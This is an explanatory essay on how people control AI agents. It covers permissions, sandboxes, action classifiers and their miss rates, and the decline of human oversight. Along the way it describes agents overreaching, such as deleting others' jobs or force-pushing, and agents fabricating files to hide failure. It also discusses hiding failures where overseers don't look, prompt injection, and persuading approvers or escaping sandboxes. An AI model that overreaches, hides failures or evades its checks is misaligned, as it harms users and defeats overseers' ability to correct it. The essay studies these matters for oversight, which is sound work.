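Ruth might also know an agent's rules and still be unable to predict what it will do. The argument from unpredictability has two premises. The first is that controlling an agent requires predicting it, and the second is that nobody can predict the behaviour of some programs from their rules. The conclusion is that if agents are programs of this sort, reading their rules will not bring them under control.

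The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the quickest way to find its result is to run it step by step. One of his favourite examples is Rule 30, a row of black and white cells that all change together. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. Starting from a single black cell, the middle cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues in a sequence that looks random. Anyone can learn the rule in a minute, but Wolfram argues that knowing it gives them no shortcut to the millionth step.

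*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. A checker that could read any agent's code and always tell whether the agent will harm someone would make this possible. One could take any harmless program, build an agent that runs it and does harm only if it stops, and ask the checker about that agent. The answer would show whether the original program stops, so no such checker can exist.

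The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that is right about all possible programs, and Ruth has only twelve agents. It is often easy to be right about a particular program. If a data-analysis agent has no means of making payments, she can know that it won't pay anyone, even if she can't predict what it will try next. A checker can also approve only the agents it can prove harmless. It will then reject many harmless agents, but it will never approve a harmful one.

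Limits on running time also matter. Turing's theorem depends on programs that may run forever, but an agent might have to stop after 30 steps, so someone could in principle try out everything it might do. If the agent chooses among 20 actions at each step, however, there are about 10³⁹ possible sequences, far too many to check in practice.

People rarely need such detailed predictions. Even Rule 30 has firm limits. Its pattern spreads by at most one cell per step, so after 1,000 steps every cell more than 1,000 places from the start must still be white. Ruth doesn't need to know which stapler her agent will choose if she knows that it cannot spend more than $2,000 a month.

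In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, an essay in Daily Philosophy, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on those who think AI can be controlled. He writes that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the problem is solvable. This is a fair complaint about plans to build something far cleverer than its makers, but an odd standard for a purchasing agent, since nobody has proved that companies can control their employees. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an argument that may trouble Ruth more, and that a proof about one agent would not answer. The argument is that designers can control a single device closely, but when many devices interact, as in algorithmic trading, the links between cause and effect get lost and nobody can ensure control of the whole.

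### Explanation as the wrong thing to ask for

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to the demand for explanations itself. He thinks its supporters want explanations so that a person can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a machine's decision. But he argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He demands reasons from his daughter when she hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. It would be absurd to require children to be explicable in general, and he thinks it is equally misguided to require this of AI.

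Robbins would judge many systems by their results alone. One of his examples is an algorithm that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detects cardiac arrest with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and does so 30 seconds sooner on average. He says it cannot cause harm because the worst it can do is miss a case that would have been missed without it anyway. He concedes in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the algorithm reports one. In that case the algorithm could make things worse, and its users would need to know when it tends to fail.

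His test is still useful to Ruth, who can't study the reasons for several thousand actions a week. She can demand an explanation for sending a client's draft to an outsider and none for ordering milk. But the test would not have helped the professor whose agent kept turning students away, since no single refusal was harmful enough to need an explanation.

Robbins also argues that explanations can secure control only where machine learning is unnecessary. If a decision requires an explanation, a person must be able to check whether the machine's reasons are acceptable, so she must already know which reasons are acceptable. But then she could write those reasons into an ordinary program, whose workings anyone can see by reading the code, instead of using machine learning.

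Robbins illustrates this with loans. A bank employee can see that being short and living in the wrong neighbourhood are terrible reasons for an algorithm to reject an applicant, and that having little debt relative to savings and a high income relative to rent are good reasons to accept one. Robbins concludes that the bank should simply program in the good reasons.

People can often tell whether a reason is good when they see it, but it does not follow that they could have listed every good reason beforehand. The employee may know that debt and rent both matter without knowing how much weight to give each. Ruth could have told at a glance that "these headsets are $3 cheaper but we can't return them" was a poor reason, yet she had not thought to include returns in the objective. Robbins accepts that a machine's explanation can reveal a consideration nobody had thought of, which people can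 then test and program in. But Ruth's list will never be complete, so explanations will remain useful to her.

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford draw on politics and the history of science to list ten limits of transparency as a way of holding algorithmic systems to account. They mainly argue that seeing what is wrong with a system changes nothing unless someone can make sense of what they see and has the power to act on it, and often nobody has both. For instance, demands for openness have had little effect on companies that trade in personal data, because those companies can withstand being exposed. Organisations can also disclose so much that readers cannot find what matters. Even the full code and training data show a system only at one moment.

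Ruth has more control than the citizens Ananny and Crawford have in mind, because she can rewrite her email agent's objective if she dislikes it, without having to shame anyone. She cannot do this for the rest of the system. If she disagrees with OpenAI's *Model Spec*, she can only complain or buy from someone else, and she has no authority over the suppliers' agents. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system instead of inside one part of it. For Ruth, that would mean asking who reads her agents' summaries, who can cancel an order, and how quickly they can do it.

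Requiring an agent to give reasons may also change its decisions. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* describes experts who have to justify themselves to the public. Those who cannot or will not invent a justification may restrict themselves to reasons the public can follow, and so lose much of what made them worth consulting. An agent that must justify each purchase in terms Ruth understands could likewise become worse at purchasing. She might accept that to get reasons she can check, as the fly researcher did when he chose a simple speed threshold.

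### Delegating to gain control

Ruth bought a purchasing agent to control the company's supplies better, and she no longer decides what the company buys. *The Control Paradox* (Di Nucci, 2020) describes the general pattern. People often introduce new technologies to improve their control over a task, then understandably fear that these technologies are taking control away from them. People delegate a task to control it better, but delegating it means giving up direct control of how it is done, so they can gain control only by giving some up.

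An earlier chapter, *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, 2014), resolves much of the apparent paradox by distinguishing control, which is a capacity, from controlling, which is an activity such as watching and adjusting. A practised tennis player no longer looks at her racket, yet she controls the ball better than a beginner who does. The activity can also occur without the capacity. A security guard who watches a bank's entrance all night while robbers tunnel in from below is controlling without having control. On this account, Ruth has handed over an activity, and she may have more control than when she chose every stapler herself.

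This holds only if she keeps overall control of what she has delegated. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio think that the requirements for overall control vary with the case. A university department controls the automatic lights in its corridor if its members can vote at a meeting to remove them, even if the lights have no off switch. Political leaders who approve the use of autonomous drones may be responsible for what the drones do, but they no longer control the drones if they have no shut-down button. By the same reasoning, a monthly review may be enough for an agent that orders milk, but not for one that can empty a bank account in a second.

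They also name two risks that justify keeping direct control. The routine that runs without attention may conflict with a person's wider goals, or an outsider may take it over and turn it against her. Ruth's agents are exposed to both risks, because their learned objectives may differ from hers and a stranger can hide instructions in an email that one of them reads.

A difficulty with treating control as a capacity is that capacities fade without use. *ParallelPilot* (2026) presents a tool that helps programmers coordinate several coding agents, follow their progress and see which ones need attention. Participants said it saved them a lot of bookkeeping, but that some of the bookkeeping had strengthened their understanding and sense of control. One described using the tool as "giving up my internal representation", and another felt they were "getting dumber". These are impressions, not measurements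 of lost skill. But if they are right, people need to exercise some control to keep it, and Ruth should go on handling a few purchases herself.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) offer another way out of the paradox in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and they point out that someone can lose it at one level and keep it at a higher one. Ruth has lost control over which stapler the company buys. Whether she still controls its supplies depends on whether they arrive when people need them and at a price she can afford. Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control: the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough variety to deal with disturbances, and enough agreement among the goals of the parts. Understanding an agent helps mostly with sensing and deciding.

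*Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes a different control paradox, in which the more people try to strengthen their control through technical means, the more complex the system may become, which weakens their control. If Ruth starts a thirteenth agent to check the purchasing agents, she has one more agent to understand. But some controls, such as taking away an agent's payment card, leave her with less to understand.

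### Steering without understanding

Understanding an agent may be neither sufficient nor necessary for controlling it. Riders control horses without knowing any neurology, and managers control employees whose minds they cannot read. Chin and colleagues point out that a political party can be in control of a country, or a teacher of a class, without an engineer's access to its workings. Wheeler notes that one can sometimes control even a self-controlling thing from outside, through circumstances that lead it to act predictably.

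These examples show that people can do without knowledge of the mechanism, but riders and managers still rely on knowing how a horse or an employee behaves. A rider knows that flapping plastic frightens horses, that this horse pulls to the left, and what it does just before it bolts. Ruth could get to know an agent in a similar way, by watching which jobs it does badly. Her knowledge would go out of date faster, because the developer may replace the model within a month, while a horse changes little in that time. Riders and managers also use fences, locks and payroll limits, which work without any understanding of the horse or employee. The equivalents for an agent are permissions and sandboxes.

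Barbosa and Barbosa argue in *You should not control what you do not understand* that control without understanding is dangerous. They warn developers against giving users controls just because they dislike feeling left out. People who don't understand a system learn it by trial and error, which is fine in a tutorial or when they can undo their mistakes, but risky when the errors matter. AI models are also hard to learn this way because their behaviour is too complex to predict from a few attempts.

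Ashby illustrates the danger with an exercise about a skidding car. The tail is sliding left or right, and the driver can turn the wheel left or right. The wheel works, and the driver has as many responses as there are disturbances. But a driver who does not know to steer towards the side to which the tail is sliding may turn the other way and make the skid worse. Ashby distinguishes this lack of information from a lack of means to act on it. A driver who cannot see through a rainy windscreen has too little information, while the crew of a ship with a stuck rudder cannot steer however well they can see. Similarly, more information about an agent does not help Ruth control it if she cannot influence it.

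Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that a successful regulator has to form a model of what it regulates. What they proved is weaker. Roughly, the simplest of the best possible regulators will respond to the system in a way that mirrors the system's states. A thermostat can do this without understanding anything, so the theorem doesn't show that Ruth must understand her agents. The model may be in an automatic check instead of in her head, provided that whoever built the check got it right.

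The most defensible position is that a person needs both some understanding and some means of acting, and that neither makes up for a complete lack of the other. Experiments are needed to show how much explanations add when people do have the means to act. Under the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, which Wood quotes, trained operators must be able to understand the weapon readily and see its status, and they must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Wood adds that an operator who presses a button before each shot may still lack meaningful control if he knows too little about the machine or the situation it is in. Ruth is in a similar position when a coding agent asks her to approve a command that she cannot read.

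## The case for limiting and automatically checking what agents may do

Ruth can't read the command that her coding agent wants to run, but she can limit the harm a bad command does. If the agent works on a copy of the company's code, on a machine that holds no customer data and no passwords, the worst it can do is ruin the copy. On this view, people control agents by limiting what they are able and allowed to do. Ruth sets a policy, software applies it to each action, and she handles the exceptions. The limits hold whether or not she understands the agent, and a program can check the five-thousandth action of the week as thoroughly as the first.

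### Managing agents like employees

*Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that controlling agents is a matter of ordinary engineering and management. People have always delegated work to others who might pursue their own goals, and organisations have learned to limit the damage. A new employee gets a key to her own office but not her colleagues'. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege, which holds that a person or program should have only the access the job requires.

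In one respect, agents are easier to limit than employees. An employee does many different tasks in a week, and unlocking only what she needs for each one would constantly slow her down. Ruth can start a fresh copy of an agent for every task, give it only the files for that task, and delete the copy if she doesn't like the result.

Software companies also have ways to catch mistakes before they reach customers. They keep every earlier version of their code, run automatic tests, have an experienced developer review each change, and may release it to 1% of users first. They developed these practices for human programmers, but the practices also work on code from agents. For big decisions outside software, organisations usually write and review a proposal before carrying it out.

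Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned in 2024 that competition might force organisations to cut back on expensive human checks. Understanding AI replies that the physical world usually limits how fast a plan can be carried out. An agent might design a factory in five minutes, but the factory would still take months to build, so a few weeks of review would add relatively little delay. This argument is good for factories but weaker for Ruth's email agents, whose proposals would take longer to review than to carry out.

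The comparison with employees has other limits. Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that make decisions people can't interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. An employee may behave well because she fears losing her job, but Ruth has no reason to expect this of an agent. Least privilege doesn't depend on that fear, because it limits an agent whatever its motives.

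### Giving each agent only what it needs

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies *least privilege* to the choice of tools, and also to whether the current step needs a tool, the details of each call, the data that comes back, and the authority that a subagent receives. For example, Ruth's booking agent might be able to see on her calendar only when she is busy, not whom she is meeting. If it starts a subagent to compare hotels, the subagent doesn't need her card number.

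It is hard to know in advance which permissions a task will need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that new subgoals can emerge as an agent works, so a fixed set of permissions broad enough for every task will often be too broad for any one of them. For example, if a purchasing agent needs old invoices for one order in twenty, permanent access exposes those invoices during the nineteen orders that don't require them.

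*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested the alternative of setting permissions for each task. It used 600 tasks at an invented company, each labeled with which of 15 permissions it required. Before the agent started a task, a small language model read the description and predicted which permissions the task would need. Noyan weighted the permissions by risk, from 1 for the least dangerous to 3 for the most, so an agent with all 15 had an exposure score of 31. Limits based only on the employee's department reduced this exposure by 27.9%, and adding the model's predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%.

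However, the system removed at least one needed permission from 21% of the test tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system ready for use should do this to fewer than 10% of tasks. The 84.4% also includes permissions the system wrongly removed. With a similar system, about one in five of Ruth's jobs would fail or come back to her with a request for more access.

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent can work without affecting anything outside. According to Understanding AI, the coding agents OpenAI Codex and Google Jules run each copy on a separate virtual machine in the cloud. Sandboxes suit Ruth's coding agents, which mostly change and test files, but they suit her email agents badly, because those agents are meant to affect people outside. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious even for coding, since someone has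 to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

### Undoing, tracing and revoking

Ruth can also limit the cost of mistakes. The simplest way is a spending cap, especially if the bank enforces it rather than the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) suggests that the companies running agents could monitor them in real time for breaches of such caps. The companies could also pause an unusually large transaction until the user confirms it, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud.

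Backups and version control make many errors in files reversible. Ruth can make other actions reversible too, for instance by holding outgoing email for an hour. But if an agent sends a client's confidential draft to a rival and the rival reads it, Ruth can't undo the disclosure. So it makes sense to give agents more freedom where Ruth can undo what they do, and to put the strictest limits on messages, payments and permanent deletions.

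When something does go wrong, Ruth needs to know which agent did it. Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, which would show that a message or request came from an agent, and perhaps which one. An identifier could come with an "agent card" that names the user and developer and lists the agent's goals, permissions and past incidents. If one of Ruth's purchasing agents ordered 400 chairs, the supplier could see whom to ask about the order. Suppliers could also refuse orders from agents that did not meet their security standards.

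Activity logs record what an agent received and did, so people can use them to reconstruct an incident. The company that runs the agent and the company that provides a tool can each keep one. The agent company's log is more useful for understanding how the tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, while the tool provider's log may reveal more about the effects of the tool itself. Logs can also reduce privacy. If agents do most of Ruth's work, their logs are close to a record of her life, and they also contain her job applicants' letters. Chan and colleagues therefore think that the amount of data collected should depend on how risky the agent's work is.

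Finally, Ruth can revoke an agent's access by cancelling its card or changing a password, but this may not stop its subagents. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a subagent. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering each subagent when it starts and giving it a credential that expires after a set period and never grants more authority than its parent has. A subagent that Ruth had forgotten about would then lose its access without her having to act. Nobody has yet tested the proposal in practice.

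### A classifier in place of a person

Fixed limits work badly for actions that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Ruth wants her coding agents to delete old test files but not a colleague's work, and the command may look the same in both cases, so someone or something has to judge which case it is. Anthropic launched Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default on most of its individual and team plans that August. Auto mode uses an action classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action before it runs.

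Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code immediately allows actions the user has specifically approved in advance and tools that can't change anything, such as those that read and search files. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because version control makes them easy to review. Everything else goes to the classifier, including web requests, most commands, changes to files elsewhere and requests to start subagents. Claude Code checks rules that forbid an action outright before any of this, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, so the classifier can't overrule them.

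Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and do more than the user would approve of while trying to help. It may make an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared file is its own. Someone may have planted instructions in a web page or file that it reads (prompt injection). Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not currently see in practice. The company tuned the classifier mainly to the first two problems, using examples from its own offices. In one, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have been somebody else's.

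The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It also removes the results of tool calls, because they may contain planted instructions. This design did better than the alternatives in Anthropic's tests. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and tool results, it caught fewer overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it caught the most overeager actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

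The checker does better here without the agent's reasons, which is almost the opposite of the hope that people can control agents by reading their reasons. Anthropic sees the two methods as complementary, since a classifier can stop a harmful action even if the agent conceals its reasoning, while someone reading the chain of thought may notice a harmful intention behind actions that look innocent.

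The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If the result is to block, the classifier goes over the same material again and reasons before deciding.

Subagents need extra checks because the lead agent's instructions appear where the user's message would normally be, so everything a subagent does may look as if the user had asked for it. The classifier therefore judges the task before the subagent starts, while it is still clear that the task came from an agent. It then checks the subagent's actions as they happen, and reviews the whole history at the end in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. If this review finds a problem, the results go back to the lead agent with a warning. On Ruth's busy afternoon, these checks would cover the coding subagents she had never instructed.

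When the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and turns to the user. In the original design, a run with no user present ended at that point. Now the agent keeps working in such a run, though the blocked action still doesn't happen, according to *Choose a permission mode*, a page of Anthropic's current manual. If Ruth leaves an agent running overnight this way, she may not hear about the exceptions she was supposed to handle.

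OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer, but uses it only when an agent tries to act outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. The agent found another way to proceed after four of the seven refusals, so only three of the 10,000 actions ended with a question to a person. At that rate, Ruth could supervise many agents, provided that the reviewer correctly picked out the actions that needed her decision.

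### What the classifier gets wrong

Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

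Suppose Ruth's agents take 5,000 ordinary actions each week and attempt five that overreach. The full classifier would wrongly block about 20 of the ordinary actions, usually making the agent retry once, and would let through about one of the five that overreach. The quick check alone would let through one every three weeks, but it would block 425 ordinary actions a week. Anthropic accepted more misses in order to interrupt agents less often, though someone with more to lose might reasonably choose differently.

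The 17% is also a rough figure, because it is based on about nine cases out of 52, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls the classifier a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run agents with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action. Few people may be that careful, since in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

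In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission for the agent to force-push, which overwrites the history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

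### Who writes the policy

Perhaps no classifier could have done much better, because the user hadn't said enough. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, using the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code and 128 tasks that deliberately leave the limits of the request unclear. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent should delete only the user's own.

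The three products' checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that went too far. Stronger models didn't help. For Codex and Qwen Code, the number of misses stayed about the same or rose. For Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added a statement of scope to each request, such as a rule that the agent could delete only files that belonged to the user and to a particular project. With these statements, the checkers approved 8–26% of bad actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the statements, they attempted no actions outside the scope in 384 runs.

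So a sentence that Ruth can read and change may help more than a better checker, as supporters of inspectable objectives would expect. But Yang and colleagues took their statements from the answer key, so every statement was complete and correct. Ruth has no answer key, and Yang and colleagues did not test incomplete statements.

They also found that checkers miss more when tool results are hidden from them. Once the scope was clear, showing the results to a range of models cut the average miss rate from 9% to 2%, because a command may identify a file or job only by a number, while an earlier result shows who owns it. Anthropic hides tool results from its classifier to protect it from planted instructions, but this also withholds information the classifier could use.

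In ordinary software, a developer can write the access policy. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent may have no such developer, only a user who describes a task in everyday language and may know nothing about security. Good defaults help such users. Anthropic supplied more than twenty editable rules about what to block. It has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending secrets outside the company.

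Users can then add rules based on what they know about their own work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes engineers at the self-driving company Nuro who forbid the most dangerous deletions outright. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let the classifier approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto goes back to checking each step himself when he works on live systems. These are success stories from a company selling a product, but the rules are sensible, and Ruth could copy all three in a few minutes.

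If she tells an agent in conversation not to publish any code, the classifier enforces the rule by reading it from the conversation each time. Anthropic warns that the rule can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. A rule in the settings that forbids the action does not have this problem.

Blycha and colleagues describe such a policy as judgment written in advance. Someone who sets the prices at which a broker should buy and sell shares has made the decision, even if she is absent when the trade happens. They argue that the law has long allowed people to control large workforces by delegating authority within a defined scope.

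They also acknowledge that rules don't constrain what they omit. Their example, from Kolt, is an agent that runs an online business profitably by dubious means. A limit on the value of each sale and a list of approved trading partners wouldn't stop it from misleading customers about prices. Nor would such limits stop Ruth's email agents from turning away most of her job applicants one by one. Limits can prevent many of the worst outcomes, but they don't ensure that an agent has the right goals.

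### Who checks the checker

The classifier is also a trained model. If Ruth needs it because her agents' learned objectives may differ from their stated ones, she has the same reason to doubt the classifier, and she would have the same reason to doubt a second classifier that checked the first. Blycha and colleagues quote the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who will guard the guards.

A second check is useful if it fails in different cases from the first. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, only 1% will get past both. If they miss the same actions, 10% will still get through. Two copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. Blycha and colleagues cite evidence that language models rate their own outputs more favourably than those of other models, and recommend using different models, mechanisms and, where possible, organisations. For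 example, a bank's spending cap works well alongside a classifier because the two share no mechanism.

They also propose that a learned checker should be able to reduce an agent's authority or call a person, but should never be able to grant authority beyond the written policy. This limits the harm a bad checker could do. It might fail to stop a $900 purchase, but it couldn't approve a $9,000 one if Ruth's limit was $1,000.

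A checker can also be much simpler than the agent it checks. The model that Noyan trained to predict permissions has only 355 million parameters, yet it was about as accurate overall as Claude Haiku 4.5, a far larger general-purpose model. Its owner can freeze it so that it doesn't change without warning, and test it on thousands of cases before relying on it. Outsiders can test a checker too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode's classifier with artificial cases. Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier, and the share of these attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

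These answers are convincing for overeager or mistaken agents, but less so for an agent that is actively trying to get past its checks. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer stopped 90.3% of artificial cases of overeagerness, but they warn that it does not guarantee security and that nobody should rely on it to stop a model that strategically hides its intentions.

A reader of Understanding AI objected more broadly that a sandbox works only if the agent can't break out, and human approval works only if the agent can't persuade people to approve its plans. The article's author doesn't expect superintelligence, so may not have found the objection pressing, but sandboxes already have to contain very capable agents. One Useful Thing's *agency and agents* explains that AI companies test their models' hacking skills in sandboxes without internet access. Blycha and colleagues report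 that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, claiming that the company had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The cap on Ruth's payment card should be harder to break because her bank enforces it, but a sufficiently persuasive agent could convince her to raise it.

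## The case for delegating less and rebuilding human oversight

An automatic reviewer that settles almost everything still leaves a few decisions to a person. If Ruth's agents took 5,000 actions a week and sent her questions at the rate OpenAI reported for Codex, she would get one or two questions a week. They would probably be hard, and she would come to them after days of not following the work. Critics think arrangements like this leave people answerable for decisions they are no longer equipped to make. They want people to delegate less, and AI companies and employers to rebuild oversight so that the person in charge has the time, knowledge and authority to oversee the agents.

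### Blame without control

Suppose Ruth asks her office manager, Tom, to approve every equipment order above $200. Tom already has a full-time job. He hasn't seen the agents' objectives and can't change them, and colleagues complain when he holds up an order to check it. He then approves $900 worth of monitors that don't work with the company's computers. He gets the blame because his name is in the log, although Ruth wrote the objective and the agent's developer decided how little the approval screen would show him.

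Passi and Singh call people in Tom's position "liability sponges". They want people to keep overseeing agents, but they object when an organisation puts whoever is nearby in charge of an agent and changes nothing else. Builders make the design choices, while the organisations that deploy the agents bear the consequences. Ruth has given Tom a job he can't do properly, and the developer has done something similar to her. In an interview with the French telecommunications company Orange, the roboticist Raja Chatila complains that the designer of an AI system "controls everything", while the user controls only how he uses it and is still held responsible. This overstates Ruth's lack of control, since she chooses her agents' tools and limits, but it is close to the truth for Tom.

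### The irony of automation

Giving Tom more time and authority would help, but Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial automation, that even a well-supported overseer gets worse at the job. She observed that automation can leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for doing them. The operator has to check that the system is working and, when it isn't, take over or call someone more experienced.

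To take over from a machine, people need the skill to run the process by hand and the knowledge to work out what went wrong. They develop that knowledge by using it and getting feedback, which they no longer do regularly once a machine does the work. They also need to know the current state of the process, which takes time to learn. Monitoring is also hard. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about Bainbridge's paper, quotes her on experiments from around 1950, which found that even highly motivated people can watch a source for no more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that people can't do the basic job of monitoring for unlikely faults.

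Ruth's programmers could go through the same process. When the coding agents arrive, the programmers review their work well because they wrote the existing code and remember where it tends to break. A year later, they have written little code themselves and their skill has faded. They have also lost what psychologists call situation awareness, because they don't know what the agents changed this week or why. Meanwhile, the agents have improved, so most reviews find nothing and the programmers read less carefully. When a serious fault appears, they are slower to notice it and worse at fixing it than they would have been at the start. This is why Passi and Singh think a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

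*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sums it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". It adds that an agent's overseer is usually also its user. A programmer who wants the code finished by Friday also has to judge whether it is safe to run, and people don't easily switch from quick, habitual decisions to slow, careful ones mid-task.

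The slogan conflates two causes. Reviewing hundreds of actions makes people tired, but they lose skill because they have stopped doing the work. Ruth's programmers would forget how to write code just as quickly if they delegated it all and reviewed nothing. Practice would help with the loss of skill, whereas rest would help only with the tiredness.

The evidence is also stronger for some steps than for others. Decades of research on automation support the general pattern, but Mitchell and colleagues describe the evidence on AI agents as still emerging. They cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite studies that found people lost skills with sustained use of AI, and one that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. The brain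 connectivity result may show only that people make less effort while a tool is helping them, not that they have lost an ability. Some of the other evidence is programmers' own accounts of how tedious reviewing has become.

### When tired approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues suspect that poor oversight could also make the agents worse. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. A tired reviewer approves a smoothly explained plan that an alert one might question. If the developer counts approvals from tired and alert reviewers alike as successes, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These give the next reviewer less reason to stop and think, so approvals become even less informative.

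Suppose an agent can present its plans in full, doubts included, or as short, confident summaries, and that reviewers approve this many out of 100:

| | Full plans | Confident summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Alert reviewers | 85 | 60 |
| Tired reviewers | 70 | 98 |

Alert reviewers send many of the summaries back and ask for details. Tired reviewers approve nearly all the summaries and put off reading the long plans. If the developer rewards whichever style gets more approvals, it will reward full plans when tired reviewers handle less than about 47% of the work, and summaries when they handle more. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the loop needs enough tired reviewers to start. Ruth could not stop it by staying alert, since a developer would pool approvals from many users.

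To support parts of the loop, Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, and that users gave good ratings to conversations with Claude in which their beliefs or actions had become less in line with reality. But they present no case in which tired people's approvals of agents' actions went into training and made later agents easier to approve, so they are right to call the loop "potential". They also see a reason to doubt that human feedback will correct the problem, which is that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models. That trend would also weaken the loop, because fewer tired approvals would reach the training data.

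Worse, an agent might learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to notice. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that could not do a task hid this, for example by fabricating files. They also warn that an agent might predict where Tom doesn't look and hide its failures there, though they don't claim that anyone has observed this.

### Giving agents less to decide

If overseers tend to get worse, one response is to give them less to oversee. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, divide systems into five levels according to how much the model decides:

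| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function | Which functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how | Which functions exist |
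| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

They collected descriptions of agents from products, surveys and news reports, and considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy, including how much an agent can help. But risks to safety, security and privacy also grow, partly because individually harmless actions can combine to cause harm. They conclude that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance, and that people should keep some control even over an AI with general, human-like abilities. Supporters of full autonomy reply that such an AI could help solve problems like hunger and climate change.

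One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake. The example supports having people who can check a machine against another source. It is much weaker support for having Tom approve the order, because he sees only the agent's own account of it.

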